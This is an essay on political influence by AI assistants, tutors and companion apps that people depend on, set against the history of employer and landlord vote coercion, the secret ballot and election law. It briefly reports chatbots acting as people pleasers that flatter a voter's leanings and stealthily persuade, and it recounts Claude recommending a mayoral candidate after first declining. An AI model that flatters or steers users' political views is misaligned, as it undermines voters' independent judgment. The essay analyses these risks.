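# Political influence by AI systems that people depend on

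## What dependence on an AI system means and when politics comes up

AI chatbots answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. People use them for office work, homework, household planning and company, and some would find it hard to stop. Political questions come up along the way, more often as an election approaches. People in democracies have long worried about political pressure from employers, landlords and others whom a voter cannot risk angering. A newer question is whether an AI system, or the company behind it, could come to hold a similar position. The answer depends largely on what exactly the user relies on.

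Three invented cases illustrate the range. A clerk at an insurance firm works all day in an assistant that the firm installed. She asks it what a ballot measure on the minimum wage would do. The firm opposes the measure, and she does not know whether her manager can read the question.

A fourteen-year-old is writing an essay with his school's tutoring program and asks it whether immigration lowers wages. The program has been right about algebra all term, so he is inclined to believe any answer it gives.

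A man who lives alone talks every evening to a companion app, a chatbot built for friendship or romance. The week before an election, he asks it who he should vote for.

### Three sources of dependence

One party depends on another when it would lose something important, such as income, schooling, help, or company, by leaving or displeasing the other. Heavy use alone is not dependence, since someone who gets a recipe from a chatbot every night may lose little by going back to a cookbook.

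The clerk's dependence is material because she needs the wages and now has to use the assistant to do her job. Her employer, not the program, has the power to dismiss her. The assistant matters politically because the employer controls it and may be able to see what she types. A pupil depends on a school for a grade in the same way.

The pupil also depends on his tutor for information, in that he cannot check what it tells him. Adults are often in nearly the same position. Chris Johnson, an Atlanta voter interviewed in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* (2026), a story first published by the New York Times, asked ChatGPT which candidate in Georgia's May primary was the most libertarian, and it suggested one. Johnson has voted in every Georgia election for 40 years and used to rely on the local newspaper for such matters. He admitted he was not sure everything in the answer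 was correct. He could have checked it, and informational dependence is mostly a matter of how much effort checking would take and whether the user will make that effort.

The man with the companion app depends on it emotionally. If he stopped using it, he would lose company, and if he disagreed with it, he might fear losing what feels like approval.

Most users depend on an AI system in more than one way. The pupil lacks knowledge and also has a grade at stake, and a clerk who starts confiding in the office AI assistant depends on it in all three ways.

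### How dependence turns into influence

Coercion means getting someone to act against their own judgment by threatening a loss. It works mainly through material dependence, and it requires something to take away and a way to find out whether the target complied. Employers who once controlled their workers' votes had both until the secret ballot stopped them from checking how workers voted. A log of conversations with an AI system could partly restore that ability, since a worker's questions about a ballot measure hint at her opinion even if nobody sees her ballot. Some users seem to sense this. Rikki Powers, a Baltimore voter in the same newspaper story, uploaded his blank ballot to Claude without hesitation but said he would never tell an AI how he had voted. Emotional dependence can also carry a threat, if an AI companion's replies turn cold whenever the user gives the wrong political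 answer.

Deference means adopting another's view because of who holds it, without weighing the reasons. It works through informational dependence rather than threats, and attachment can strengthen it. Deference is often sensible, as when a patient takes the pills a doctor prescribes. It is harder to defend when the answer depends on the person's own values as well as on facts, as the choice of a candidate usually does.

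Persuasion changes a person's view by giving them reasons, evidence or appeals to weigh. It doesn't require dependence, because a stranger with a good argument can do it. Dependence gives an AI system more opportunities to persuade, since the user keeps coming back. The best evidence so far suggests that these opportunities matter less than many people feared. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found that undisclosed arguments slipped into eight weeks of ordinary use moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread), compared with 0.36 for one openly persuasive conversation.

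Undue influence is a legal term for pressure or abuse of trust that keeps a person from choosing freely. Election law and contract law define it differently. Election law has mostly focused on pressure on voters, which is close to coercion and to material dependence. Contract law also covers advisers or carers who exploit a relationship of trust, where the relevant dependence is informational or emotional. A companion app that steered a lonely man's vote would look more like undue influence as contract law defines it.

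Two kinds of organisation shape how an AI system behaves, the provider and the deployer. The provider is the company that trains an AI model and offers it to others, as OpenAI does with the models behind ChatGPT and Anthropic does with Claude. The deployer is the employer, school or app maker that puts the model in front of users. Deployers can add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user normally does not see. With one line in a system prompt, the clerk's employer could instruct her assistant to decline questions about ballot measures, or to mention the firm's position whenever the minimum wage comes up. The clerk's provider and deployer are different organisations, but when someone uses ChatGPT at home, OpenAI is both.

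### From everyday tasks to attachment

People can become emotionally dependent on an AI system that is not a companion app. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that this mostly happens by accident, much as colleagues become friends. A worker asks a chatbot to help write a tense email and, while explaining the background, complains about the recipient. The chatbot replies sympathetically, and next time the worker says a little more. The chatbot is available when friends are asleep or busy, and confiding in it carries no risk of embarrassment and burdens nobody. A good experience raises the user's opinion of what a chatbot can offer, so they are more likely to turn to one the next time something goes wrong. Shi and colleagues add that companies that measure success by time spent and return visits have an incentive to make the chatbot agreeable,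 and that its memory of past conversations deepens the attachment.

Their main evidence is a study run with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked with ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. The conversations covered personal, open-ended or non-personal topics. Participants reported at the start and end whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among those assigned personal topics, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. With open-ended topics, the fall was 5.4% and the rise 9.5%. Preferences barely changed among people who kept to non-personal topics.

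The result for non-personal topics limits the argument. A month of purely practical talk barely affected whom people wanted to confide in, so the shift seems to need some personal content. Because the study assigned the topics, it cannot show how often practical talk turns personal on its own. For evidence of that, Shi and colleagues rely on an analysis of a Reddit community devoted to AI companions, where many members had not set out to find one. That analysis doesn't show how many other people used AI for practical tasks and never formed such a relationship. The month-long study also relied on self-reports about confiding and did not measure political trust.

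Still, the finding makes it risky to classify systems by what their makers call them. JCOTS, the technology commission of Virginia's legislature, reached the same conclusion on policy grounds in *AI Chatbots* (2026). It found no meaningful policy distinction between "AI companions" and general chatbots that people use for companionship. An office assistant or a tutor can become a confidant, and a rule that covers only companion apps would not apply to it.

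### How many people, and how often

About half of American adults use chatbots, and a quarter use them almost daily, according to a 2026 Pew Research Center survey that JCOTS cites. In 2025, Pew found that 64% of teenagers used chatbots, including 28% who used them almost daily. About 14% of adults use chatbots for companionship or emotional support. That is a little over a quarter of adult chatbot users, which fits a survey that Shi and colleagues cite, where about a quarter of users had turned to AI for emotional support. Emotional support makes up only around 3% of conversations on both ChatGPT and Claude.

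Political talk is likewise a small share of use, spread over many people. The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), published in mid-October, which analysed 250,000 conversations from a single recent week. Politics, broadly defined to include public policy and social issues, accounted for about 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai, the company's consumer app. Elections or voting accounted for about 0.51%. Requests to be told whom or what to vote for accounted for about 0.01%, or roughly one in fifty of the conversations about elections or voting.

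Political conversations became much more common as voting approached. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10% of US conversations touched on politics and more than 5% concerned elections or voting. The election share was about ten times that of the autumn sample. Primaries in the spring had a smaller effect. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis of data Anthropic had released, compared eight states that held primaries in May with 22 that voted later. The political share of conversations rose from about 0.4% to 0.5% in the May states and hardly changed in the others. Free Systems estimated that a primary increased the political share by about 20%.

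These counts use different definitions, which explains some of the apparent contradictions between them. Free Systems counted a conversation as political if politics was its main subject. Anthropic's autumn figure included anything broadly related to politics, which probably explains most of the gap between half a percent and 5.75%. Anthropic's earlier review, *Elections and AI in 2024*, covered all the company's products, including software that other firms had built on Claude, so it is not a clean baseline for 2026.

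| Period | What the count covers | Politics | Elections or voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 as a whole (Anthropic) | All Anthropic products | not given | under 0.5% |
| Weeks before the November 2024 vote (Anthropic) | All Anthropic products | not given | just over 1% |
| April and May 2026 (Free Systems) | US Claude conversations, by main subject | about 0.5% | not given |
| One week, autumn 2026 (Anthropic) | US Claude.ai conversations | about 5.75% | about 0.51% |
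| Election Day 2026 (Anthropic) | US Claude.ai conversations | about 10% | more than 5% |

In most of these conversations, people are looking for information. Nearly half of the political requests in the spring data ended in an explanation, and only 3% ended in advice or a recommendation. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) gives no comparable shares, but the questions it lists are similarly practical: how to register, where to vote, when the deadline falls, and who won. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask for help weighing the options or deciding in judicial races and ballot measures, which few people follow. Voters have the least to check an answer against in those contests, so requests for help deciding are concentrated where informational dependence is greatest.

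NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson of Morgantown, West Virginia, who already used ChatGPT for meal planning, job hunting and household chores when he spent hours going through his ballot with it in September. Other voters told NPR they relied on chatbots for races with little news coverage. Johnson called ChatGPT a people pleaser. Rafael Batista, who studies how AI affects behaviour, told NPR that a chatbot may select material that favours the way a voter already leans, leaving the voter more confident without having learned much.

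Mia Taylor of Los Angeles photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Claude declined at first, but after she described her politics and asked for progressive sources and strategic options, it advised her to choose the incumbent mayor, Karen Bass, over a rival on the city council. It is unclear how a count of voting requests would classify that exchange, since Claude first declined and then recommended a candidate. Robert Siebelink, facing 61 candidates for governor of California, filled in his whole ballot in under half an hour with Claude's help and called it the most informed voting he had ever done. These stories show what such conversations are like but not how common they are, because reporters sought out people who had had them. By early November, McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead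 voters*, was describing millions of Americans turning to AI for election information, and chatbots that got voting facts wrong and recommended candidates.

Even a rate of one in ten thousand means 10,000 requests for a voting recommendation in every 100 million conversations, alongside about 510,000 conversations about elections. The share of conversations also understates the share of people who ask. If each user has 100 conversations in the month before an election, and one user in a hundred asks once whom to vote for, the rate is one in ten thousand conversations. Free Systems compares this with Facebook, whose executives used to point out that politics made up only about 6% of what users saw. That figure was accurate, but it did not settle the argument over how the site affected elections.

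Claude also accounts for only a small share of these conversations. According to Evertune's *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms*, between 70% and 85% of people asking AI models about the parties or the midterms used ChatGPT. Evertune is a marketing company and used its own panel of users, so the figure is rough.

None of these counts covers the people in the three cases separately. Claude.ai is a consumer app, so Anthropic's 2026 figures leave out an assistant that an insurance firm has built for its clerks. They also don't distinguish pupils from other users or cover dedicated companion apps. Politics could come up less often with a tutor or a companion than on Claude.ai, because the talk is about algebra or the day's troubles. It could also come up more often, because a companion may be all someone has to talk to on the evening before a vote.

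## How employers and landlords controlled votes, and what the secret ballot changed

For much of the nineteenth century, employers and landlords in several countries could tell the people who depended on them how to vote and expect obedience. Coercion requires a loss to threaten and a way to see the vote, and they had both. The loss was usually of a job or a home. An overseer could not punish a man for his vote without knowing what it was, and a neighbour who saw the vote but had no power over him could only disapprove.

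### When a voter obeys

A voter obeys an employer or landlord when *p* × *L* > *v*, where *p* is the chance of being seen disobeying, *L* is the loss that would follow, and *v* is what voting freely is worth to the voter.

In an invented example, a labourer would give up $10 to vote his own way, but would lose $200 in wages if his employer dismissed him for it. With a foreman standing beside the ballot box, the chance of being seen is about 90%, so the expected loss is $180 and he votes as his employer wants. If a secret ballot cuts the chance to 2%, which allows for gossip and careless remarks, the expected loss falls to $4 and he votes as he likes.

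Voters with more to lose need better secrecy. The worker's break-even point is a 5% chance of being found out, so he can still vote freely if the actual chance is 2%. But if he also rents his house from the employer, and would lose $1,000 in all, his break-even point drops to 1%, and the same 2% chance is enough to make him vote as the employer wants.

This simplification puts a price on political conviction and assumes that an employer who sees a wrong vote always punishes it. It leaves out gratitude, habit and loyalty, which matter a good deal in the British case. A voter also responds to the chance of punishment he believes he faces, which may be far from the true one.

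### American workplaces before the secret ballot

Until about 1890, it was easy to see how an American voted. Voters picked up one party's ticket and carried it to the ballot box in public view. *Mind How You Vote, Boys* (Cohn-Postar, 2020) gathers cases of economic pressure on voters between 1873 and 1896, many from testimony in disputed congressional elections.

As city road crews in Portland, Maine, left for the polls in 1880, their overseer, Staples, shouted after them to "vote for your bread and butter" and warned that he would be on their track. A foreman went along and stood about five feet from the ballot box. One bricklayer whispered to Democratic poll workers that he would have cast a different ballot if he could. Another man went home rather than vote for a Republican ticket he did not support. The rest voted as their bosses wanted. Another Portland employer, a builder named Whitmore,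 felt safe enough to boast to a well-known friend of the losing candidate that he had turned dozens of votes this way.

In the 1886 congressional election at Almaden, a company town beside a mercury mine in California, the shade of a voter's ticket showed which party he was voting for. Voters collected their tickets at the company store, and the two parties' tickets were noticeably different shades, although state law required white paper. At the polls, an inspector held each ticket while he read out the voter's name. The mine's cashier stood nearby with a list of registered voters and a pencil, and workers widely believed that a mark against a name meant dismissal.

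The losing candidate, a lawyer named Frank Sullivan, took testimony from hundreds of people but failed to persuade Congress to overturn the result. His evidence needs to be read with some care. It was Sullivan who suggested that intimidation was "in the very air of Almaden", and a teamster only answered yes. The coloured tickets and the cashier's list are stronger evidence.

The Manchaug mill in Massachusetts shows how an employer could make its threats credible by making an example of one family. In 1878 Terrence Kennedy, a retired veteran, tried to arrange a speech for Benjamin Butler, a candidate for governor with a pro-labour platform. Kennedy did not work for the mill, but most of the relatives he lived with did, and the mill owned their home. Before the election it served the family with eviction and discharge notices, but let them stay until polling day and vote as they pleased. The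 family's few votes mattered less than letting other workers see that it was about to lose its home and jobs. Some of those workers told Kennedy at night that they still wanted to vote their consciences, but that winter was close and they had families. On election day the mill's bookkeeper handed out the company's ticket and watched who took it.

An employer could put pressure on voters without making an explicit threat. Peter McGuire, a union leader from New York, described to a Senate committee how the Amoskeag mill in Manchester, New Hampshire, did this in the early 1880s. Before an election, a worker heard which ticket his overseer was going to vote, perhaps more than once a week, and when he voted, someone watched his ticket closely. Nobody told him he would lose his job for voting differently, but workers understood that many of the men dismissed in the next layoff would be those who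 had done so. McGuire was an outsider with a cause, and his account is second-hand. If it is right, the mill could see how its workers voted and make them fear for their jobs without saying anything that a court could easily call intimidation.

### Threats that did not depend on seeing the vote

Just before the 1880 election, workers at the Sanford Mills in Maine found notices all over the building warning that the mills would have to close if the Democrats won. The reasoning was that Democrats would remove the tariff that protected the mills from foreign competition.

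Reformers of the period approved of what they called "campaigns of education", which tried to win votes with economic arguments instead of marches and rallies. Cohn-Postar argues that employers used such campaigns to disguise threats. One witness said a co-worker at Sanford had switched to the Republicans because he feared losing his job. The witness said the notices had "probably more or less" intimidated the men.

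A mill owner might sincerely believe that a lower tariff would ruin his mill, and he might be right. A worker would want to know that before voting. But the worker would hear it from the person who decided whether the mill stayed open, and had no way to check whether it was true.

Unlike Staples's shouting, the placards threatened a loss that depended on the election result, not on how each man voted, so nobody had to watch the ballot box. A worker who believed the notice had as much reason to vote Republican in secret as in front of his foreman. Norman Kelley, who owned a quarry on an island in Lake Erie, combined both kinds of threat in 1884. He warned that he would discharge half of his seventy men if the Democrats won, and that he would naturally keep those who had voted "for our interest and their own". A secret ballot would have stopped him from choosing whom to keep by how they voted,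 but his men would still have had reason to fear that a Democratic win would put half of them out of work.

Employers could also stop a man from voting, and they needed only a good guess at his opinions to do it. In Minneapolis, some kept likely opponents at work all day on election day. A Portland carriage driver who meant to vote Republican was sent on a thirty-mile round trip on election morning and got back too late to vote.

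### How common it was, and what ended it

John McAulif, a socialist engineer, told Congress that employers controlled 15,000 to 20,000 of the 55,000 to 60,000 voters in Chicago. No one can check that figure, and Cohn-Postar accepts that no one can know how many votes economic pressure changed. A digest of disputed congressional elections from 1865 to 1871 contains four references to economic intimidation, and the digest for 1876 to 1880 contains dozens. Part of that rise may reflect greater attention to the problem, but the cases come from mines, mills, shipyards and farms across the country, and lawyers could call witnesses to rebut them. They are good evidence that the practice was widespread, though they reveal little about how many elections it decided.

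White employers in the South had threatened the livelihoods of Black voters since at least 1867. Cohn-Postar argues that politicians began to treat such pressure as a threat to democracy only when it affected many white workers in the North. In the South, violence accompanied the economic threats. The historian Eric Foner thinks white supremacists turned to violence partly because those threats had failed to keep Black voters from the polls.

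Nearly every state outside the deep South passed a secret ballot law between 1888 and 1892. *Vote for your Bread and Butter* (Cohn-Postar, 2021) reports that 92% of Americans voted in secret by the presidential election of 1896. Many large employers feared the monetary policy of William Jennings Bryan, the Democratic candidate, and pressed their workers hard to oppose him. But they could no longer see how workers voted, so they concentrated on what workers said about politics. Cohn-Postar judges that this was less effective.

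Other changes besides the secret ballot also reduced the pressure on voters. Elections became less close, the economy steadied, and newspapers had made this kind of bullying embarrassing. In 1906 a caller told Frank McCrary, a Kansas City probation officer, to pledge his vote if he wanted to keep his job. McCrary reported the call to his supervisor and threatened to resign unless city employees could vote freely. The secret ballot helped McCrary, but so did his supervisor, who backed him and did not want bad publicity.

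### Why a good job gives an employer power

The threat of dismissal is weak against workers who can quickly find an equally good job. *Land and Power* (Baland and Robinson, 2006) explains why many rural workers had more to lose from dismissal, and how landlords profited from this.

Their argument starts with farm work. A landlord cannot watch how hard each labourer works and sees only the harvest. To make effort worthwhile, he pays more than the labourer could earn elsewhere and dismisses him if the harvest is poor. Economists call the surplus over the worker's next best option a *rent*. The landlord pays it to get the work done, but once it exists he can also make the job conditional on the labourer voting as told.

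An example with invented numbers shows when controlling a vote is profitable. Suppose the left-wing party will pay a left-wing labourer 10 for his vote, and the enjoyment of voting for that party is worth another 4 to him, so his free vote is worth 14. The right-wing party will pay his landlord 10 for the same vote. If the job is no better than the alternative, the landlord has to raise the labourer's pay by 14 to get the vote, and loses 4 when he sells it. If the job is already worth 6 more than the alternative, the labourer will give up his vote for a raise of 8, and the landlord makes 2.

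In general, controlling a worker's vote is profitable when the rent exceeds his attachment to his own party, as it does here, where the rent is 6 and the attachment is 4. A party can reward the landlord with cash, favourable policies or a seat in parliament. The model also explains why parties in corrupt elections often got votes in bulk from employers instead of buying them one by one. It implies that, other things equal, an employer who offers a better job than anyone else nearby gains more power over the worker's vote.

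### Chile's ballot reform of 1958

Baland and Robinson tested this in Chile. Permanent workers called *inquilinos* lived on the country's large estates. They were poor, but better off than the migrant labourers they would join if the landlord expelled them. Landlords taught them to sign their names, because only literate men could register, and went with them to vote. Each party issued its own ballot paper, so a voter who wanted the Socialist one had to ask for it. A law of May 1958 replaced these with a single official ballot that listed every party.

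If landlords controlled votes, right-wing parties should have done especially well in places with many inquilinos before the reform and lost that advantage afterwards. Baland and Robinson compared the 1957 and 1965 parliamentary elections in 246 municipalities, which they split into two groups at the median ratio of inquilinos to registered voters.

| Right-wing share of the vote | 1957 | 1965 | Change (points) |
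|---|---|---|---|
| Municipalities with fewer inquilinos | 32.1% | 15.9% | −16.2 |
| Municipalities with more inquilinos | 49.1% | 18.8% | −30.3 |
| Gap (points) | 17.0 | 2.9 | −14.1 |

The right lost ground everywhere, so its overall decline is weak evidence of the ballot's effect. The gap nearly closed, which is stronger evidence. A statistical analysis that followed each municipality over time showed the same pattern. In 1957, a larger share of inquilinos was associated with a larger right-wing vote, but by 1965 the association had disappeared.

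The exact size of the effect is in doubt. When Baland and Robinson allowed each province to have its own trend, the results weakened, and in some versions chance could explain them. The change was also smaller and less certain in the 1961 election. Some inquilinos may have left the right because they finally had a party they liked. The Christian Democrats, a new party that appealed to rural voters, grew from an average of about 9% across the provinces in 1957 to 36% in 1965. Secrecy still mattered, since a worker who had to ask for his ballot in front of his landlord could not easily vote for a new party. But the growth of the Christian Democrats makes it hard to credit all 14 points to the reform. The reform also didn't bring the left to power at once, since a Conservative won the presidency the year it passed.

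### Britain's Ballot Act and "legitimate influence"

British voters had even less privacy than American ones. History Today's *Voting Before the Secret Ballot* describes how a voter gave his name and address to a clerk and announced his choice aloud in front of the candidates' representatives. Printers often published poll books that listed each man's vote, so a landlord could later check how his tenants had voted.

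Few people could vote, and defenders of open voting thought each voter held his vote in trust for the whole community, which therefore had a right to see how he used it. The philosopher John Stuart Mill held that voting in public encouraged a sense of duty. Earl Russell, a former prime minister, called it an Englishman's privilege (PoliticsHome, 2025). Open voting could also help people without votes. In 1828 Irish Catholics, most of whom could not vote, got Daniel O'Connell elected by putting pressure on those who could.

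Landowners also argued that what radicals called coercion was "legitimate influence", which came naturally to a man with property, education and a long connection with his tenants. Some even held that a landlord could do what he liked with his own, including his tenants' votes. But in an 1872 debate recorded in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, one peer cited a relative who abhorred this doctrine yet still wanted public opinion, rather than secret voting, to stop intimidation.

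Supporters of the secret ballot described harsher coercion, especially in Ireland. Gráinséir's *Irish Legal Heritage* quotes the Liberal MP Edward Leatham, who described estate agents rounding up tenants days before a poll. He said soldiers escorted the tenants to the polling place, where they were kept behind locked doors until they voted in front of the landlord or his agent. Leatham was arguing for the ballot bill, and he probably chose the worst cases he knew.

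The House of Lords rejected the bill in 1871, but it became law in July 1872. Under the Ballot Act, the voter took an official paper listing all the candidates into a screened compartment, marked it, folded it and put it in a closed box. Officials could still use numbers on the papers to match a vote to a voter if someone challenged the election. Britain still has a version of this system, in which only an election court can order such a trace, according to a factsheet from Wychavon District Council. In the earlier condition, *p* therefore stayed slightly above zero, but the landlord no longer controlled it.

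According to History Today, some landlords got round the Act by barring individual tenants from voting, or by punishing a whole village if it failed to support their candidate. Landlords could no longer see how each tenant voted, but they could still see the local result. Collective punishment is a weaker threat, because if one tenant's vote has only a 1% chance of tipping the village, even a $200 loss gives him only $2 worth of reason to obey. It can still work if neighbours police one another. Candidates could no longer check how the people they bribed had voted, so they began to spend money on turnout instead.

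### The Welsh evictions after the 1868 election

After the general election of 1868, Liberals accused landowners in the Welsh counties of Carmarthenshire and Cardiganshire of evicting at least seventy tenants for voting Liberal. These were among the most notorious charges against British landlords. The story became part of Welsh national history, and for more than a century few historians checked it.

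*The Anatomy of an Eviction Campaign* (Cragoe, 1998) re-examines newspaper reports of the evictions. A Liberal paper had sent the radical journalist John Griffith to tour the two counties, and he named the tenant and landlord in 41 cases. A Conservative paper then printed his reports and invited the landlords to answer. In three cases the landlord said he knew of no eviction, and in another three he denied a political motive without saying more. Cragoe sorted the remaining 35 by the landlord's explanation.

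| Landlord's explanation | Cases |
|---|---|
| Poor farming | 12 |
| The tenant had arranged to leave before the election | 8 |
| The tenant broke or refused the letting agreement | 5 |
| Other reasons, such as age or the end of a lease | 5 |
| "Insolence" | 5 |

Some landlords' innocent explanations are fairly credible, although landlords had every reason to offer them. The Reverend John Davies claimed that his politics had cost him his farm. His landlord replied that he had twice given Davies notice for bad farming, once before the election year, and offered to go to arbitration. Eight witnesses supported the landlord and one supported Davies, whose lawyers dropped the case. Another landowner, J. S. Harford, pointed out that thirteen of his fourteen tenants had voted Liberal. Three had left after saying they would not want their farms at a new valuation, and the rest were still there. Tenants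 also had a motive to exaggerate, because Liberals were raising money to compensate victims.

In the five "insolence" cases, by contrast, most of the tenants were long-standing, one with fifty years on the estate, and nobody had complained about their farming before the election. Mrs Brigstocke, who owned the Blaenpant estate, evicted David Evans after twenty years. She blamed his family for threatening letters and for urging other tenants to break their promises to vote Conservative. Evans himself had not voted for either side. Another of her tenants had voted Liberal and kept his farm.

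Cragoe concludes that many Welsh landlords put up with a Liberal vote but not with Liberal campaigning. In a north Wales case that fits this pattern, R. G. Duff complained to his agent that his tenant John Owen had made himself "conspicuous" by speaking at a Liberal meeting, and added that there was now an opportunity to get rid of him. Owen lost his farm a year later. A secret ballot would not have protected him, because Duff's complaint was about a public speech. Baland and Robinson likewise point out that an employer can still punish workers for demonstrations, union work and anything else he can see.

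Cragoe's correction is persuasive about the evictions, but evictions are a poor measure of fear, because a landlord whose threats all worked would have evicted no more tenants than one who never threatened anybody. Harford's thirteen Liberal voters are better evidence, since they evidently did not expect to lose their farms. A Liberal vote may also have made some landlords less forgiving. A neighbour of one evicted tenant wrote that the man's vote had acted as a microscope, through which his landlord suddenly noticed small faults in his farming.

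### Fear, favours or deference

Cragoe's article is part of a longer dispute about why tenants voted with their landlords. Norman Gash attributed it to a half-feudal loyalty mixed with gratitude for past help. D. C. Moore wrote of "deference communities" that followed their natural leaders. Richard Olney, who studied Lincolnshire, thought tenants were making a sensible bargain, partly in the hope of future favours. Frank O'Gorman added that a landlord who punished tenants risked the disapproval of his own class, and J. R. Fisher showed that farmers could defy their landlords when they cared enough.

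J. H. Whyte argued that Irish landlords rarely evicted tenants over votes, because it did not work. K. T. Hoppen thinks this is too lenient on the landlords. They customarily let tenants fall behind on rent, so a landlord could ruin a disobedient tenant by suddenly demanding the arrears, and present it as an ordinary business matter.

Of these explanations, fear and the hope of a favour work only if the landlord can find out how the tenant voted. Loyalty and deference do not depend on that. A tenant who thinks his landlord understands politics better than he does will vote the landlord's way in private too. So if dependent people vote differently once the ballot is secret, fear or favours probably explain much of how they voted before.

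By that test, Chile's landlords relied mainly on being able to see how their inquilinos voted. If the inquilinos had voted for the right out of loyalty, most of the gap should have remained after the reform. The smaller change in 1961 may partly reflect habits that faded slowly.

The British evidence is less clear. After the 1872 Ballot Act, English miners, Irish nationalists and Scottish crofters elected MPs to represent their own interests, which suggests that open voting had been holding them back. Yet the Conservatives dominated the elections of the 1880s and 1890s, which suggests that fear was not the only reason ordinary voters had supported the landed class. PoliticsHome singles out Ireland as the part of the United Kingdom where secret voting made a fundamental difference. That supports Hoppen's darker view of Irish landlords, although historians disagree about how much the Act helped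 the nationalist leader Charles Stewart Parnell. Too much else changed in those years for election results to settle the question, and modern experiments can isolate deference far better.

The mix probably varied from place to place. Fear mattered most where one person controlled voters' jobs and homes and could also see how they voted, as in Almaden or on a Chilean estate. It cannot have mattered much on a Welsh estate where most tenants openly voted against their landlord and stayed on.

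### What secrecy cannot do

The Marquess of Ripon, the minister who introduced the ballot bill in the House of Lords, argued that the ballot would weaken the influence of landlords and employers only where it made voters act against their convictions for fear of harm. In the debate of 10 August 1871, recorded in Hansard's *Second Reading*, he said he thought their influence was valuable when it worked by "bringing conviction" to a less educated voter's mind, and he did not want to end it.

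Ripon expected landlords' advice to carry more influence under the secret ballot. While a landlord could punish a tenant for his vote, a decent landlord hesitated to give political advice because it sounded like an order. The tenant hesitated to ask for it because his neighbours would say he had voted as he was told. With the vote hidden, both could speak freely. Ripon had reason to stress this, since he was reassuring a chamber full of landlords, but his logic is sound because advice is easier to trust when the adviser cannot punish anyone for ignoring it.

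Secrecy therefore protects voters who would otherwise vote against their own opinions under pressure, such as the bricklayer in Portland. It does not help the Sanford mill hand who has come to believe, rightly or wrongly, that a Democratic victory will close the mill. Separate laws came to govern what employers may tell their workers.

The secret ballot has the same limit for the insurance clerk who asks her office's AI assistant about the minimum wage. Her employer cannot see how she votes, but if months of slanted answers have already changed her mind, she will freely vote according to her new opinion.

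## Laws against political pressure that stops short of a threat

After ballots became secret, employers could still punish workers for their opinions, campaign to them at work and make them listen. Legislators wrote separate rules against each of these, and British election law also has a rule about religious leaders. Most of the rules let an employer argue for a candidate or a policy, but they differ on what makes the argument an offence.

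### Punishment for a vote or an opinion

The first American laws on the subject dealt mainly with threats. *Laws Protecting Private Employees' Speech and Political Activity Against Employer Retaliation*, a post by the law professor Eugene Volokh on The Volokh Conspiracy, begins with colonial statutes such as South Carolina's of 1721, which forbade anyone to "overawe, affright, or force" a voter against his conscience, or to threaten him afterwards for how he had voted. A South Carolina jailer named Fargues McDowell broke the statute in the early nineteenth century. He had released a prisoner before trial and threatened to lock him up again if the man voted for a candidate McDowell disliked.

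From 1839, states began to mention jobs in their laws against threatening voters. Pennsylvania barred threats of "loss of any appointment, employment or pecuniary benefit" meant to influence a voter, and Ohio, Connecticut and Massachusetts passed similar laws by 1852. Connecticut's governor, Isaac Toucey, called such threats a combination of bribery, undue influence and intimidation. The comparison with bribery makes sense because if a man may not sell his vote for $10, he should not have to give it up to keep $10 of his wages.

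A ban on threats does not stop an employer from saying nothing before the election and dismissing people after it, as workers at the Amoskeag mill expected theirs to do. During Reconstruction, when the federal government oversaw the defeated South after the Civil War, Republicans feared that white employers were pressing their workers to vote against the party. Between 1868 and 1870, Louisiana, the Carolinas and Texas outlawed dismissing workers for a past vote as well as threatening to do so. In some places Union generals issued these rules as military orders, and offenders could face a military commission.

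In 1868 Louisiana and South Carolina went further and protected most private employees from discrimination over their "political opinion". This protection mattered more once the ballot was secret and employers turned their attention to what workers said. John Owen, the Welsh tenant who lost his farm after speaking at a Liberal meeting, would have needed a law like these, though they covered workers and not tenants.

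Nearly every American state now forbids employers to discriminate against people for how they voted. Volokh, in *Should the Law Limit Private-Employer-Imposed Speech Restrictions?*, points out that these laws have some use even though ballots are secret, because workers mention how they voted or answer truthfully when asked. Political speech is less widely protected. About half of Americans live in places that protect at least some of it from private employers. Some of these places protect political speech in general, while others protect only particular acts, such as signing a petition or giving money to a campaign.

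Workers elsewhere have much less protection than many of them probably assume. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech from the government, not from private firms. Most American workers are also employed "at will", meaning that their employer can dismiss them without giving a reason. Even where a statute protects workers, they have to show that their politics were the real cause of the dismissal. An employer who keeps quiet about his motive is hard to catch, like the Irish landlord who called in a disobedient tenant's arrears.

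### Pay envelopes and placards in New York

Some employers who paid wages in cash added political messages to the pay envelopes. Section 17-150 of New York's Election Law, which the state senate publishes as *Duress and intimidation of voters*, still covers this practice. It first prohibits anyone from threatening a person with "injury, damage, harm or loss" to obtain a vote, or inflicting it because of a past vote. It then adds two rules for employers only, which differ in how much of a threat an employer must make to break them.

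The rule on pay envelopes applies all year. It covers any "political motto, device or argument containing threats, express or implied" that is intended or calculated to influence workers' political opinions or actions. An envelope printed with "Vote for Smith" is legal, but one printed with "Vote for Smith if you want more of these" probably isn't, because an implied threat is enough. A prosecutor could argue that the words about threats apply only to "argument", which would make any political motto in a pay envelope a crime. That reading is strained, since the rest of the section is about intimidation.

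The rule on placards applies only to handbills and placards in the workplace within ninety days of a general election. It bans "any threat, notice or information" that a particular ticket's or candidate's victory or defeat will stop work, close the business or cut wages. Read literally, "notice or information" includes an honest forecast. The Sanford Mills notices, which warned workers in 1880 that a Democratic victory would close the mills, would have broken this rule even if the owners believed the warning. But the same sentence also bans "other threats, express or implied", and a defence lawyer could argue from the word "other" that the legislature meant only threatening notices.

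New York bans political messages in pay envelopes only if they contain an express or implied threat. Read literally, the law also bans placards that link the election result to jobs or pay, even without a threat. A plain endorsement is legal in a pay envelope or on a placard.

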